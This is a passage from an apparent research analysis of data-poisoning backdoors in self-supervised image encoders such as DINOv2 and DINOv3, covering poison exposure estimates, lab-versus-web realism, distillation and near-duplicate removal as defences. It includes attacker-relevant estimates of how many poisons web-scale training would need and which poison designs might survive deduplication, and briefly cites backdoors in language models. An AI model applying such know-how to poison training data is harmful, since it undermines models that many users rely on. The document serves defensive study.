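Carlini and Terzis trained for 30 passes in all their experiments, and the language models were trained on their text once regardless of its size. Adding clean data therefore didn't reduce how often either kind of model trained on each poison. But image encoders make far fewer passes through web-scale collections than through laboratory datasets, so they train on each poison fewer times as the dataset grows.

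DINOv2's largest network trained for 625,000 steps on batches of 3,072 images, or 1.92 billion images in total. That is about 13.5 passes over LVD-142M. With 650 poisons in the training set, poisons would have appeared about 8,800 times in total, or once every 71 batches on average.

DINOv3 probably made even fewer passes. Siméoni and colleagues trained its largest network for a million steps. Batches as large as DINOv2's would give 1.8 passes over the 1,689 million images in LVD-1689M, and batches of 4,096 would give 2.4. These figures are slightly too high because training also used some images from ImageNet-1k. The same training method can make far more passes over a smaller dataset. According to *Growing to See* (2026), the public recipe for training DINOv3 on ImageNet-1k uses 125,000 steps and batches of 2,048, which comes to about 200 passes.

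The next table compares these exposures with those in poisoning experiments. It includes *CleanCLIP* (2023), which studied defences for models trained on captioned images and put 1,500 poisons into Conceptual Captions. The exposures and spacing are calculated. The DINOv2 and DINOv3 rows are hypothetical, and the ImageNet-100 row assumes batches of 256 and 200 passes through the data, a common training length in these experiments.

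| Training run | Poisons | Passes | Exposures | Batches per poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder on ImageNet-100 | 650 | 200 | 130,000 | 0.8 |
| *CleanCLIP* | 1,500 | 64 | 96,000 | 16 |
| Carlini and Terzis | 300 | 30 | 9,000 | 10 |
| DINOv2 on LVD-142M | 650 | 13.5 | 8,800 | 71 |
| DINOv3 on LVD-1689M, batches of 4,096 | 650 | 2.4 | 1,600 | 630 |
| DINOv3 on LVD-1689M, batches of 3,072 | 650 | 1.8 | 1,200 | 850 |

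With the same 650 poisons, DINOv2 would train on a poison about 15 times less often than a laboratory encoder, and DINOv3 about 80 to 110 times less often. These gaps are much smaller than the gaps in poison rate, which are 1,100-fold for DINOv2 and 13,000-fold for DINOv3.

The wider spacing could help or hurt the attacker. At one poison per 71 batches, only about 60 of DINOv2's 625,000 batches would contain more than one. In the language-model experiments, models needed more poisons when the researchers packed many into each batch, perhaps because the effect depends on the number of separate steps that include a poison. DINOv2's loss also has a term that spreads out the features of images processed together, which could push poisons apart, but at this spacing poisons would rarely be processed together.

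The attack could fail if the encoder forgets the trigger between exposures. When the researchers continued training on clean text for 1,700 steps or more, the language-switching backdoor faded only slowly. That many steps is much longer than the average gap between exposures for DINOv2 and at least twice the gap for DINOv3. But that backdoor was already at full strength when the clean training began, and an encoder that has only begun to learn a trigger might forget it faster.

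If the total number of exposures is what matters, an attacker would need about 9,600 poisons in LVD-142M to match the laboratory's 130,000 exposures, and between 54,000 and 71,000 in LVD-1689M. These figures may be too high, because the backdoor often forms well before training ends. When Qian and colleagues used laptop as the target, the backdoor had reached roughly full strength after 60 passes, or about 39,000 exposures. Matching that number would take about 2,900 poisons in LVD-142M and 16,000 to 21,000 in LVD-1689M. All these estimates assume that a new poison has the same effect as repeating an old one, which nobody has established. Thousands of different pictures seen a few times each might teach an encoder the trigger better than 650 pictures seen 200 times each, since the trigger would be the only detail they all share.

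## Whether the laboratory setup measures the real risk

The standard experiment differs from a web-scale encoder in dataset size, networks, training views, later tasks and the measure of success. Some of these differences make the risk look larger in the laboratory than it really is, and others make it look smaller. The last column of the table is a judgment based on the evidence discussed below, much of which is indirect.

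| | Laboratory | Web-scale encoder | Likely effect on the measured risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category frequencies | About equal | Very uneven | Unclear |
| Network | 11 to 86 million parameters | Up to 6.7 billion | Understates it |
| Views of each picture | Usually two | Ten, mostly small crops | Unclear, may overstate it |
| Labels for the later classifier | 1% or 10% of a small dataset | Often many more | Usually understates it |
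| Categories in the later task | The same as in pretraining | Whatever the user needs | Overstates it for a chosen target |
| Use of the features | Naming the main object | Also segmentation, depth and text | Unclear, may overstate it |
| Target | Random, then averaged | The attacker's choice | Depends on how free that choice is |
| Measure | False positives | Wrong decisions | Overstates it for weak classifiers |
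| Distillation | None in the main tests | Used for small released models | Overstates it if the data are clean |

### Category balance

In the standard experiment, the trigger appears on half the images in one category, so it is half as common as a typical object category. On the web, a few subjects are extremely common and many are rare, and 650 triggers among more than a billion pictures would be rarer than most things people photograph. This suggests that experiments on balanced data overstate the risk. But the attacker's target can also be rare, and poisoned images might then outnumber clean pictures of it, which would help the attacker.

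Web pictures also carry watermarks, logos and stickers on every kind of subject. An encoder trained on millions of these pictures might learn to ignore small marks, or it might become better at telling them apart. These are all inferences, and the standard experiment can't show which effect is stronger because every target in it had about the same number of pictures.

DINOv3's training data were partly balanced, like the datasets used in laboratory experiments. According to Siméoni and colleagues, a tenth of the training batches contained only ImageNet-1k images, and the rest mixed the web collections with other datasets.

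### Larger networks

The ResNet-18 in the standard experiment has about 11 million parameters, and the ViT-B that Qian and colleagues attacked has 86 million. DINOv3's largest network has 6.7 billion, about 80 times as many as ViT-B.

The attack worked better on ViT-B, the larger of the two laboratory networks, with an average success rate of 39% compared with about 9% on ResNet-18 trained with MoCo v2. It also needed fewer poisons on ViT-B. When Qian and colleagues poisoned every picture of the target category instead of half, average success rose only from 38.8% to 50.4%. Halving the poisons thus reduced the attack's success by less than a quarter on ViT-B, but by almost three-quarters on ResNet-18 (calculated). The attack may therefore work on bigger networks with too few poisons to succeed on ResNet-18. Network size wasn't the only difference, though, because Qian and colleagues also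 used a newer training method, and their probe classified 69% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 50% for ResNet-18.

That difference in accuracy may be part of the explanation. Qian and colleagues found that accuracy and the strength of the backdoor rose together early in training, and the poor encoders from Jigsaw and RotNet hardly learned the backdoor. An encoder that barely recognises Rottweilers has no clear group of Rottweiler features to attach a trigger to. If this inference is right, DINOv3's much better features would make it more vulnerable. The masked autoencoder may be an exception because it had good accuracy but a weak backdoor, though its test is hard to compare with the others.

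Other kinds of training offer weaker support. *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (2022) reports that patch triggers worked slightly better on transformers, the type of network behind DINOv3, than on older convolutional networks, but the attacker in those tests also changed the labels. For language models, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports that the backdoor grew stronger with model size, though success also depended on the trigger. With the same share of poisoned data, the backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter model succeeded about 92% of the time when the trigger was an ordinary file path in the user's request, but only 10% of the time when it was a rare string in an unrelated task.

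### Different views and losses

MoCo v2 and BYOL compare two views of each picture. Siméoni and colleagues cut each picture into two large crops and eight small ones. Their batches contain 4,096 pictures, so the higher of the earlier estimates of DINOv3's exposures applies. In the usual form of this method, the teacher sees only the large crops. For each large crop, the student has to match the teacher's output from each of the other nine crops. That gives 18 comparisons per picture, of which 16 pair a large crop with a small one.

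A small crop will often miss a small trigger. When Saha and colleagues put the trigger in only one of two views, the attack almost entirely failed, so most of DINOv3's comparisons might contribute little to a backdoor. But the other two comparisons resemble those in the laboratory and may be enough to create one. The effect of DINOv3's masked objective on a trigger is unknown.

Small changes to the views can greatly affect an attack's success. Qian and colleagues tried i-CutMix, which mixes parts of different pictures during training, on encoders with Rottweiler as the target. It reduced the attack's success to a low level, even though they didn't try to remove the poisons.

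DINOv3's loss also sorts pictures among learned reference points called prototypes. Its image-level objective has about 256,000 of them. If LVD-1689M's pictures were spread evenly, each prototype would get about 6,600 (1.689 billion divided by 256,000), ten times the 650 poisons in the standard experiment. Pictures with the trigger might gather around a prototype of their own or join the target's, and only the second outcome would produce the error the attacker wants. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) notes that most poisoning studies of self-supervised learning contain little about how poisons change the way a model groups images.

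A limited search found no study that poisoned the pretraining of an encoder with DINOv2's combination of losses, and none that poisoned an unlabeled training set larger than ImageNet-1k. The largest experiments found were Saha and colleagues' two ImageNet-1k runs and the ImageNet test of PoisonedEncoder. Larger experiments may exist, but the published evidence for web-scale encoders is currently extrapolated from other losses and much smaller collections.

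### What users do with the features

The standard probe is trained on 1% of the labels, or about 13 pictures per category. With ten times as many, false positives in Saha and colleagues' tests rose in 23 of the 30 combinations of target and training method and fell in the other seven (counted from their results). They rose from 607 to 3,379 for MSF with goose as the target, but fell from 916 to 429 for BYOL with ambulance. The attack would therefore usually work better against a user with plenty of labels than it did in the 1% tests.

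A user could weaken a backdoor by retraining the encoder. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) found that fine-tuning on a small amount of trusted clean data greatly weakened backdoors in supervised classifiers. But one of DINOv3's selling points is that it works well without fine-tuning, so laboratory tests on frozen encoders are realistic in this respect.

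The laboratory experiments are less realistic in their choice of categories. The probe on ImageNet-100 sorts pictures into the same 100 categories that the encoder saw in pretraining, and the target is always one of them. Someone who uses DINOv3 to sort factory parts has no "Rottweiler" category for triggered pictures to fall into. Li and colleagues tested a case where the target category was missing and found that the trigger can still cause errors, but the attacker no longer controls which ones.

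Many users also want to do more than classify images. DINOv3's features support segmentation and depth estimation, which use separate feature vectors for small patches of the image. A backdoor that changes the vector for the whole image might leave the vectors for patches far from the trigger almost unchanged, but the standard probe doesn't measure this.

Models that answer questions about pictures raise a similar problem because they rely on detailed features from an encoder. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, Liu and Zhang (2025) tested whether two poisoning attacks could make CLIP's features for triggered pictures resemble those of one chosen picture. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same direction in feature space, the biggest increase was from 0.232 to 0.265. Both attacks used captions and were designed to cause misclassification, not to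 reproduce the details of a particular scene, so the result doesn't contradict their success against classifiers. It suggests that an attack can change the category a model assigns to a picture without giving the attacker control over a longer description of it.

### What an average over ten targets hides

Saha and colleagues chose their targets at random, which is better than picking ones that happen to work. But ten targets is a small sample when results vary so widely. The following figures are calculated from their tests with the 1% probe. The intervals assume that the ten target-trigger pairs are a random sample of the possible pairs.

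| | MoCo v2 | BYOL | MSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean false positives | 461 | 1,442 | 830 |
| Median | 405 | 1,006 | 616 |
| Lowest and highest | 96 to 1,480 | 289 to 3,682 | 14 to 2,520 |
| Approximate 95% interval for the mean | 170 to 750 | 680 to 2,210 | 250 to 1,410 |
| Targets with success above 10% | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Targets with success above 50% | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

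The trigger caused more than half of the eligible pictures to be misclassified as the target in only three of the 30 encoders. The tabby cat category accounted for almost a third of MoCo v2's false positives, and the mean falls to 348 without it. MSF had a clearly higher mean than MoCo v2, but the intervals overlap, and MSF had more false positives for only seven of the ten targets. BYOL had more than MoCo v2 for all ten, so that difference is much more reliable.

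The relevant figure depends on the attacker. For someone who wants pictures misread as ambulances, it is the result for ambulance, which was 103 false positives with MoCo v2 and 2,520 with MSF. An attacker who would accept any target could try several and use the one that worked best, so the mean would understate the threat. The worst result also matters to a developer who wants to know how bad an attack could be.

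Testing many encoders doesn't guarantee a wide range of targets. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023) tested a detection method on 333 backdoored encoders, but chose only one target label from each attack dataset.

### False positives and wrong decisions

A false positive means the classifier gave a picture the attacker's intended label, but it might have been wrong without the trigger too. Compared with a clean encoder, a poisoned BYOL encoder led to about 1,410 more false positives on average, but only about 715 fewer correct answers on triggered pictures. Roughly half of the extra false positives were probably pictures the classifier would have got wrong anyway. These figures are calculated from Saha and colleagues' averages.

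Accuracy on triggered pictures fell by 14 points with BYOL and 15 points with MSF, so the two were almost equally vulnerable by this measure, although BYOL had 1.7 times as many false positives. MSF put some of the newly misclassified pictures in categories other than the target, and neither false-positive counts nor attack success rates include those errors.

The two measures would be closer for a more accurate classifier. Classifiers using DINOv3's features reach about 88% accuracy on ImageNet-1k, so most images that a trigger caused to be classified as the target would otherwise have been classified correctly. An attack with the same success rate would therefore do more damage than in the laboratory.

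### A precedent from supervised classifiers

Schwarzschild and colleagues warn about how much such results can depend on the setup. They first recreated the original tests of four poisoning attacks on supervised classifiers, averaging 100 trials each. They then changed one condition at a time, and finally tested six attacks under common rules. These rules limited how much an attacker could alter a picture and required the classifier to learn a new task or train from scratch.

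The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10. In the two middle columns, the network had been pretrained on clean CIFAR-100 pictures. The attacker knew which network the victim used in one of these columns but not in the other.

| Attack | Original setup | New task, known network | New task, unknown network | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex Polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
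| Clean Label Backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden Trigger Backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Not recreated | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Witches' Brew | Not recreated | Not tested | Not tested | 26% |

A single change often weakened an attack. Random flips and crops, which are standard in image training, cut the success rate of Feature Collision to 51% and that of Convex Polytope to 19%. Hidden Trigger Backdoor's success rate fell to 18% when the victim used a ResNet-18 instead of an older network. Feature Collision targets one particular picture, and flipping that picture left to right cut the attack's success rate to 7%.

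Some attacks still worked on a larger dataset, TinyImageNet. When the classifier trained from scratch, Witches' Brew succeeded 32% of the time and Bullseye Polytope 44%. Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that many existing methods posed no practical threat but some recent ones were concerning.

The results of Schwarzschild and colleagues apply only partly to encoders. Several of the attacks they tested compute changes to a picture for a particular network, so these attacks do worse on a different one. The attack on encoders by Saha and colleagues pastes a ready-made square onto pictures and needs no such network. Its coloured squares come from Hidden Trigger Backdoor, an earlier attack by some of the same researchers, but the square stays fully visible in the poisoned pictures. Saha and colleagues also trained from scratch, used random crops and chose random targets, which avoided several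 of the weaknesses that Schwarzschild and colleagues criticised.

Schwarzschild and colleagues found that larger trigger patches worked much better. A 50-by-50-pixel patch covers about 5% of a 224-by-224-pixel image, so an attacker who needs a less conspicuous mark might do considerably worse than the standard experiment suggests.

### Poisoned data and tampered encoders

Some of the highest success rates in research on encoder backdoors come from attacks that tamper with a trained encoder, as in *BadEncoder* (2021), rather than poisoning a web collection. Liu and Zhang's BadVision attack fine-tunes a clean encoder with a loss designed for the attack. It made models that describe images give false descriptions of images containing the trigger more than 99% of the time.

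The 99% rate shows that an encoder can contain a very effective backdoor, but it provides almost no evidence on whether ordinary training on poisoned web pictures would create one.

An attacker who tampers with an encoder must instead get people to use the altered copy. *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition* (2023) describes attackers publishing the copy on a website that resembles the original. It also states that an attacker may be unable to poison the original training of a large vision model, so it includes tests that insert the backdoor by fine-tuning a clean model. This threat is realistic for people who download models from strangers. Downloading DINOv3 from Meta removes most of it, but would not remove any poisons in Meta's training data.

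Research on defences often covers both poisoning and attackers with more control over the model. *DEFUSE* considers one attacker who can only add poisons to unlabeled data and another who controls the data, the architecture and the whole training process. *BackdoorIDS* concentrates on third-party encoders, whose training data the user usually can't inspect. Among attack papers, *FIDA* (2026) also distinguishes poisoning from direct changes to a model, and *BadCLIP++* (2026) calls poisoning the more realistic route for models that depend on large captioned datasets. A success rate from any of these papers is evidence about web poisoning only if the attacker in that test could do nothing but contribute training images.

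### Distillation

A backdoor in a large encoder may not reach the many users who run a smaller copy of it. Developers often make small encoders by distillation, in which a small network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of a large trained one (the teacher). The student copies the teacher's behaviour only on the pictures it is shown, so if none of them contains the trigger, it may never learn how the teacher responds to it.

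Saha and colleagues tested distillation as a defence. Their method measures how similar the teacher's features for each unlabeled picture are to its features for a random set of other pictures, and the student learns to reproduce these similarities. The teachers were MoCo v2 encoders poisoned by the strongest version of the attack, in which every training picture of the target category carried the trigger.

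| Clean data used for distillation | False positives on triggered pictures | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 1,683 | 50.1% |
| 25% of ImageNet-100 | 38 | 44.6% |
| 10% | 45 | 38.3% |
| 5% | 54 | 32.1% |

With a clean quarter of the dataset, the backdoor practically disappeared, but accuracy fell by 5.5 points. Smaller clean sets removed nearly as much of the backdoor but far more of the encoder's ability to recognise ordinary pictures. For comparison, the paper reports an average of 23 false positives on triggered pictures for MoCo v2 encoders trained only on clean data. Recalculating that average over all ten targets gives 29.

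Siméoni and colleagues also used distillation to make DINOv3's smaller transformers, which have between 21 million and about 800 million parameters. They trained these models to learn from the frozen 6.7-billion-parameter network, with the same objective as in the first phase of that network's training. They did this to make models that take less compute to run, not to remove the effects of poisoning, and they don't mention a separate set of trusted images in their section on distillation.

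If the students had trained on the same web collection as the teacher, they would have seen the same poisons, and the backdoor could have passed to them. A student might even learn a backdoor that its teacher lacks. A good teacher gives a Rottweiler with a coloured square roughly the same features as any other Rottweiler, and the student could learn to produce those features partly in response to the square. Both possibilities are inferences, because Saha and colleagues distilled only on clean pictures.

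Repeating their defence with a clean quarter of LVD-1689M would require about 422 million trusted images. ImageNet-1k would be much easier to check, but it is less than 0.1% of the size of LVD-1689M, and in the laboratory even using a clean 5% lowered the student's accuracy by 18 points.

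## Whether removing near-duplicate images also removes poisons

The web contains many copies of the same pictures, and developers often remove near-duplicates before training an encoder. Oquab and colleagues did so for DINOv2 to reduce redundancy, increase diversity and keep their evaluations fair. They did not do it for security, but in the sceptical argument it is one of the steps that would discard an attacker's images. Whether it would depends on what the software treats as a duplicate.

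### What a copy detector matches

DINOv2's pipeline relied on copy detection, which matches images derived from the same original even if someone has cropped, recompressed or drawn on them. *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues, 2022) introduced the pipeline's detector, SSCD, for content moderation, where a platform needs to recognise new uploads of a picture that a moderator has already judged harmful.

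Under their definition, two images are copies only if they come from the same two-dimensional source image. Two photographs of one dog taken a second apart are not copies, and neither are two different photographs with the same sticker on them.

SSCD is itself a small encoder that turns each image into 512 numbers. It learns by contrastive training but differs from a general-purpose encoder in two ways.

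Pizzi and colleagues trained SSCD on altered copies of images. Besides the usual crops, flips and colour changes, they strongly blurred half of the copies, added emoji to 20% and text to 10%, and recompressed 20%. In a few cases they blended two pictures or pasted part of one into another, and trained SSCD to match the result to both sources.

The other is an extra term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KoLeo}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\left(\min_{j}\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert\right)$$

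Here $z_i$ is the vector of view *i*, *N* is the number of views, and *j* runs over views of other pictures. The term is large when any view has a close neighbour from a different picture, so training pushes such neighbours apart. DINOv2's loss contains the same term at a low weight. Copy detection uses a much higher weight, which separates pictures of the same kind of object. A copy detector should place two Rottweiler photographs far apart, although a general-purpose encoder should place them close together. When Pizzi and colleagues raised the weight in a preliminary test, copy detection improved but ImageNet classification accuracy fell.

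SSCD's accuracy depends on how heavily a copy is edited. The DISC2021 benchmark has a million reference images and 50,000 queries, of which 10,000 are copies, many with severe edits. On a measure of how well a single similarity threshold separates true copies from other pairs, SSCD scored 61.5 out of 100, compared with 13.1 for SimCLR, a general-purpose method. A version of SSCD trained on ImageNet ranked the correct original first for about 78% of copies. On Copydays, a smaller benchmark, SSCD scored 98.1. A coloured square covering 5% of an otherwise unchanged photograph is probably a light edit by these standards, so SSCD should usually match the altered photograph to its original. This is an inference, because the benchmarks were not built from poisons.

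Pizzi and colleagues also list weaknesses of SSCD. It largely ignores text, so it confuses text-only images. It may treat different photographs of the same landmark as copies, and it often misses copied material that fills only a small part of a collage. They add that precise matching often needs a second check on each candidate pair. Oquab and colleagues describe no such check in DINOv2's pipeline.

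### DINOv2's two passes

After a simpler hash-based filter, Oquab and colleagues computed SSCD vectors for the whole pool, which their appendix puts at 1.3 billion images and their main text at 1.2 billion. The first pass then worked as follows:

1. For each image, find the 64 images with the most similar vectors.
2. Link every pair whose cosine similarity is above 0.6, on a scale where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction.
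3. Treat all images connected by a chain of links as one group.
4. Keep one image from each group and discard the rest.

This reduced the pool by about 15%, to 1.1 billion images. Two dissimilar images can end up in the same group if a chain of other images links them.

The second pass compared the remaining images with the datasets later used to evaluate the encoder. The team lowered the similarity threshold to 0.45, so less similar images also counted as matches. If a group contained an evaluation image, the team discarded every web image in it. This removed about 356 million images, or 32% (calculated from the rounded totals), and left 744 million.

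Both thresholds are lower than the usual 0.75, which SSCD's developers recommend and at which 90% of matches on DISC2021 are correct. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026), in *MONET*, used SSCD with the usual threshold to clean an open dataset of 104 million captioned images for training image generators. When they inspected pairs at different similarities, those above 0.75 were consistently near-duplicates, while those below it were related but distinct pictures, such as different frames from one series. Most images with no real duplicate had a similarity below about 0.5 to their nearest neighbour.

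DINOv2's second pass therefore probably discarded many images that were not copies of anything in the evaluation datasets. Even if those datasets contained 10 million images, a hypothetical figure, the pass would have removed about 36 web images for each one. Similarities may not be directly comparable between the two collections, though, because an image is likely to have closer neighbours in a larger pool.

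### What would happen to three kinds of poison

The table shows the expected effect of DINOv2's procedure on 650 poisons of each kind. All the entries are inferences from how SSCD works.

| Kind of poison | After the first pass | After the second pass |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger on 650 unrelated photographs | Most remain, fewer if the pool also contains the originals | Many probably remain, but some resemble evaluation images too closely |
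| 650 poisons built from three reference images | Between about 3 and 650, depending on how much of each poison the shared object fills | The same, minus any that resemble evaluation images |
| A trigger on 650 different benchmark images | Most remain | Few or none remain |

#### A trigger on many unrelated photographs

Saha and colleagues' 650 poisons share a coloured square, but under SSCD's definition they have 650 different sources.

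SSCD's training is also unlikely to teach it to match them. In each batch of 4,096 pictures, about 1,600 of the 8,192 views have an emoji (calculated from the stated 20%). Training pulls together two views of the same picture whether or not either has an emoji, and pushes apart views of different pictures even when both have one. An overlay is a poor clue to whether two images match, so SSCD should learn to ignore it.

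Pizzi and colleagues' comparison with SimCLR supports this. SimCLR often matched images that shared a kind of distortion, such as slanted text or blur. SSCD found the correct original for 39% of copies where SimCLR failed, and the reverse happened for only 0.3%.

Dai and colleagues found that triggered images cluster together in the features of some encoders trained on the poisons. But Pizzi and colleagues trained SSCD beforehand on separate datasets of about a million images each, so it can't learn to recognise a trigger from poisons in a web pool.

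A shared mark could still give two images a high similarity score if it filled most of the frame. Aubin and colleagues found that SSCD scored two bar charts with the same template but unrelated data at 0.92, and two quotations printed beside the same portrait at 0.91. Each pair shared nearly its whole layout, whereas two Rottweiler photographs with the same small patch share only about a twentieth of their area.

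CTRL's invisible trigger probably makes little difference to SSCD either. Pizzi and colleagues suggest that training with strong blur makes SSCD less sensitive to fine noise, so it would tend to match a CTRL poison with the original image rather than with other poisons.

If all 650 poisons survived both passes, removing duplicates would concentrate them slightly. Their share of the pool would be about 1.2 times the original after the first pass, which shrank the pool from 1.3 to 1.1 billion images, and 1.75 times the original after the second. But the second pass could remove more of the poisons than the third of images it removes on average, because dog photographs are probably closer to ImageNet pictures than most web images are.

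#### Many poisons from a few reference images

Attacks that reuse a few reference images are more vulnerable to copy detection. CorruptEncoder builds 650 poisons from three reference images, so each cut-out object appears in about 217 poisons. If SSCD grouped all the poisons containing the same object as duplicates, only three poisons would remain after deduplication.

It is uncertain whether SSCD would flag CorruptEncoder's poisoned images as near-duplicates. Aubin and colleagues show that SSCD rated some pictures of the same subject on different backgrounds as highly similar, and CorruptEncoder's images are made in a similar way. SSCD was also trained on mixed pictures, which should help it match a composite to its parts. However, Pizzi and colleagues warn that SSCD often misses copied material in a small region, so it might miss a small object on a large background. Lu, Nie and colleagues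 (2025) argue in *Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection* that detectors trained to match whole views struggle with sophisticated edits because they don't learn which fine details correspond.

Chains of links would make DINOv2's procedure stronger than SSCD's accuracy on single pairs suggests. If only 5% of the pairs among 217 poisons scored above 0.6, and these links were spread at random, each poison would still have about 11 links on average (216 × 0.05), and nearly all the poisons would end up in one group. Real links would not be random, so this is only a rough guide. Poisons might also be linked to the photographs that supplied their backgrounds, which would divide them among other groups.

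Near-duplicate removal might work even better against PoisonedEncoder. Every poison aimed at the same picture contains that picture, so if the picture fills enough of each image, all of those poisons could end up in one group of near-duplicates.

Deduplication could therefore cancel the practical advantage of needing only a few reference images.

#### Altered copies of benchmark images

Most laboratory poisons are altered copies of benchmark images. If someone posted Saha and colleagues' poisons on the web, DINOv2's second pass would probably delete them, because ImageNet-1k is one of its evaluation datasets and a photograph with a small patch should have a similarity score well above 0.45 with the original. Clean ImageNet pictures would still reach the training set because the pipeline adds them directly from the original dataset.

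This expectation depends on which images the second pass covered. According to the appendix, the pass compared the pool with both the training and test parts of the evaluation datasets, but the main text mentions only test and validation images. If the main text is right, patched training images, which Saha and colleagues used, might survive.

The protection is also a side effect of filtering meant to keep evaluations fair. This filtering removes images close to particular benchmarks, regardless of whether they contain a trigger.

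### Which image from a group survives

When SSCD correctly matches a poison to its original, it still doesn't know which of the two is altered. Oquab and colleagues kept one representative from each group, and their description of the step gives no rule for choosing it. If the choice is random, the probability that the representative is a poison is

$$P = \frac{m}{m + c}$$

where *m* is the number of poisons in the group and *c* is the number of clean copies.

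Suppose an attacker makes 650 poisons from different photographs, and the pool contains one clean copy of each photograph. On average, 325 poisons and 325 clean copies would remain. With nine clean copies of each photograph, an average of 65 poisons and 585 clean copies would remain. In both cases, the number of poisons falls but the ratio of poisons to clean copies stays the same. Removing near-duplicates would therefore help if an attack needs a certain number of poisons, but would do little if the attack needs poisons to make up a certain share of these images.

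Typical photographs probably had few copies in DINOv2's pool by this stage. Removing near-duplicates reduced the pool from 1.3 to 1.1 billion images, so each group contained about 1.2 images on average.

When deduplication keeps a poisoned image, it deletes the clean near-duplicate. It could therefore turn some of a web attacker's additions into replacements, as in the standard experiment.

Some pipelines do specify which near-duplicate to keep. Aubin and colleagues kept the image with the highest resolution and broke ties with an aesthetic score, but neither measure shows whether someone has altered the picture. Because they ran their watermark detectors after removing duplicates, a marked copy could have replaced an unmarked original before the detectors ran. If the detectors then removed the marked copy, the dataset would lose the picture altogether. If they missed the mark, only the altered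 version would remain. A simple safeguard would be to discard or inspect any group whose members differ by a small added mark, but ordinary watermarks and logos would produce many such groups.

### Removing images that are alike in meaning

Semantic deduplication compares features that represent what an image shows, so even different photographs of similar scenes can count as duplicates. Abbas and colleagues introduced the best-known version, SemDeDup, in 2023.

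*Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) applies the approach to video. Its developers computed features for each clip, divided the clips into 10,000 clusters and compared all pairs within each cluster. They kept the highest-resolution clip from each set of duplicates, which removed about 30% of the training data. Clustering makes the comparison computationally feasible, but the method does not compare similar clips that fall in different clusters.

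Applied to images, this approach could remove some poisons that copy detection would miss. Many of the 650 patched Rottweiler photographs would probably fall into the same cluster, and the more similar ones might count as duplicates. But clean Rottweiler photographs would also count as duplicates of each other and of the poisons. The pipeline would remove both kinds without preferring to keep the clean ones, so the number of poisons would fall, but their share of the category might stay about the same. These are inferences, and the result would depend heavily on the similarity threshold.

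A poisoned feature extractor would also affect the two methods differently. SSCD was trained on fixed datasets, but semantic methods often reuse a large general-purpose encoder. If that encoder had a backdoor, it might represent pictures containing the trigger as similar, whatever object they show, and the method might then treat them as duplicates. This would help remove new poisons only if they used the same trigger as the backdoor.

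### Deduplication in other pipelines

DINOv2 is unusual in publishing its thresholds. The table lists what is known about DINOv2 and four other collections. All the percentages except the Cosmos figure are calculated.

| Collection | Method | Similarity threshold | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LVD-142M, for DINOv2 | Hashing, then SSCD | 0.6, then 0.45 against evaluation datasets | 15%, then 32%, in the two SSCD passes |
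| LVD-1689M, for DINOv3 | No separate step described with the data preparation | – | – |
| LingBot-Vision's 161 million images | Deduplication, method not specified with the data preparation | – | – |
| MONET | Hashing, then SSCD | 0.75 | 4.5% in the SSCD pass |
| Cosmos video | Semantic clusters | Not given | About 30% |

The DINOv3 paper doesn't describe a deduplication step, but there may have been one. Siméoni and colleagues built part of their training data with a retrieval procedure similar to the one used for DINOv2, which worked on a deduplicated pool. LVD-1689M came from clustering and balanced sampling. Near-identical images would tend to fall into the same small cluster, so the sampling could limit their number even without a copy detector. But it would not apply the same rule of keeping one image per group, and its effect on poisons has to be worked out separately.

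*Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline modelled on DINOv2's for a more recent encoder, LingBot-Vision. Fu, Tan and colleagues selected 161 million images from 2 billion and mention deduplication alongside retrieval. They give neither a threshold nor a count of removed images, so we can't estimate how many poisons deduplication would leave.

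MONET's pipeline also used perceptual hashing, which reduces pictures to tiny greyscale versions and compares their coarse patterns. Aubin and colleagues report that it tolerates small overlays but fails after crops and flips. It should therefore match a photograph to its original if the only change is a small added patch, but it would be much less useful against composites. It can also wrongly match unrelated pictures with the same layout, such as single objects on a white background.

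### How to measure the effect

The published tests of SSCD measure how well it finds edited copies, and the descriptions of these pipelines report how many images each step removed. Neither gives the retention rate of poisons, which is the share of them in the pool that survives curation. Measuring it directly would take three steps:

1. Add known poisons of each kind to a large collection of clean web images. As a control, add the same photographs without the trigger to a separate copy of the collection.
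2. Run DINOv2's procedure on both copies, and record which images it removes and which member of each group it keeps.
3. Divide the retention rate of the poisons by that of the controls.

A result near 1 would mean that the procedure treats poisons like ordinary images. For CorruptEncoder, the natural control would be the same composites without the trigger, to separate the trigger's effect from that of the repeated object. If 650 poisons were each kept or removed independently, the standard error of the retention rate would be at most 2 percentage points. Poisons that share a reference image would not be independent, so testing them would require many sets of reference images.

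The test should use thresholds of 0.45, 0.6 and 0.75 and pools of several sizes, because a larger pool contains more images that could connect two groups. It should also vary the number of clean copies of each original. MONET would be a convenient starting point. Aubin and colleagues have released SSCD vectors and a search index for all of its images, so researchers would only need to compute vectors for the images they add. Because MONET is already deduplicated, those additions would have to include extra clean copies.

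The number of poisons that survive deduplication doesn't show how well the backdoor survives, because its strength may not fall in proportion to their number. Researchers could train one encoder on the full poisoned set, another on the deduplicated set, and a third on the full set after randomly removing as many poisons as deduplication did. If the backdoor were weaker in the second encoder than in the third, deduplication would be removing the poisons that contribute most to it.

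## Whether choosing images by similarity to seed images filters or concentrates poisons

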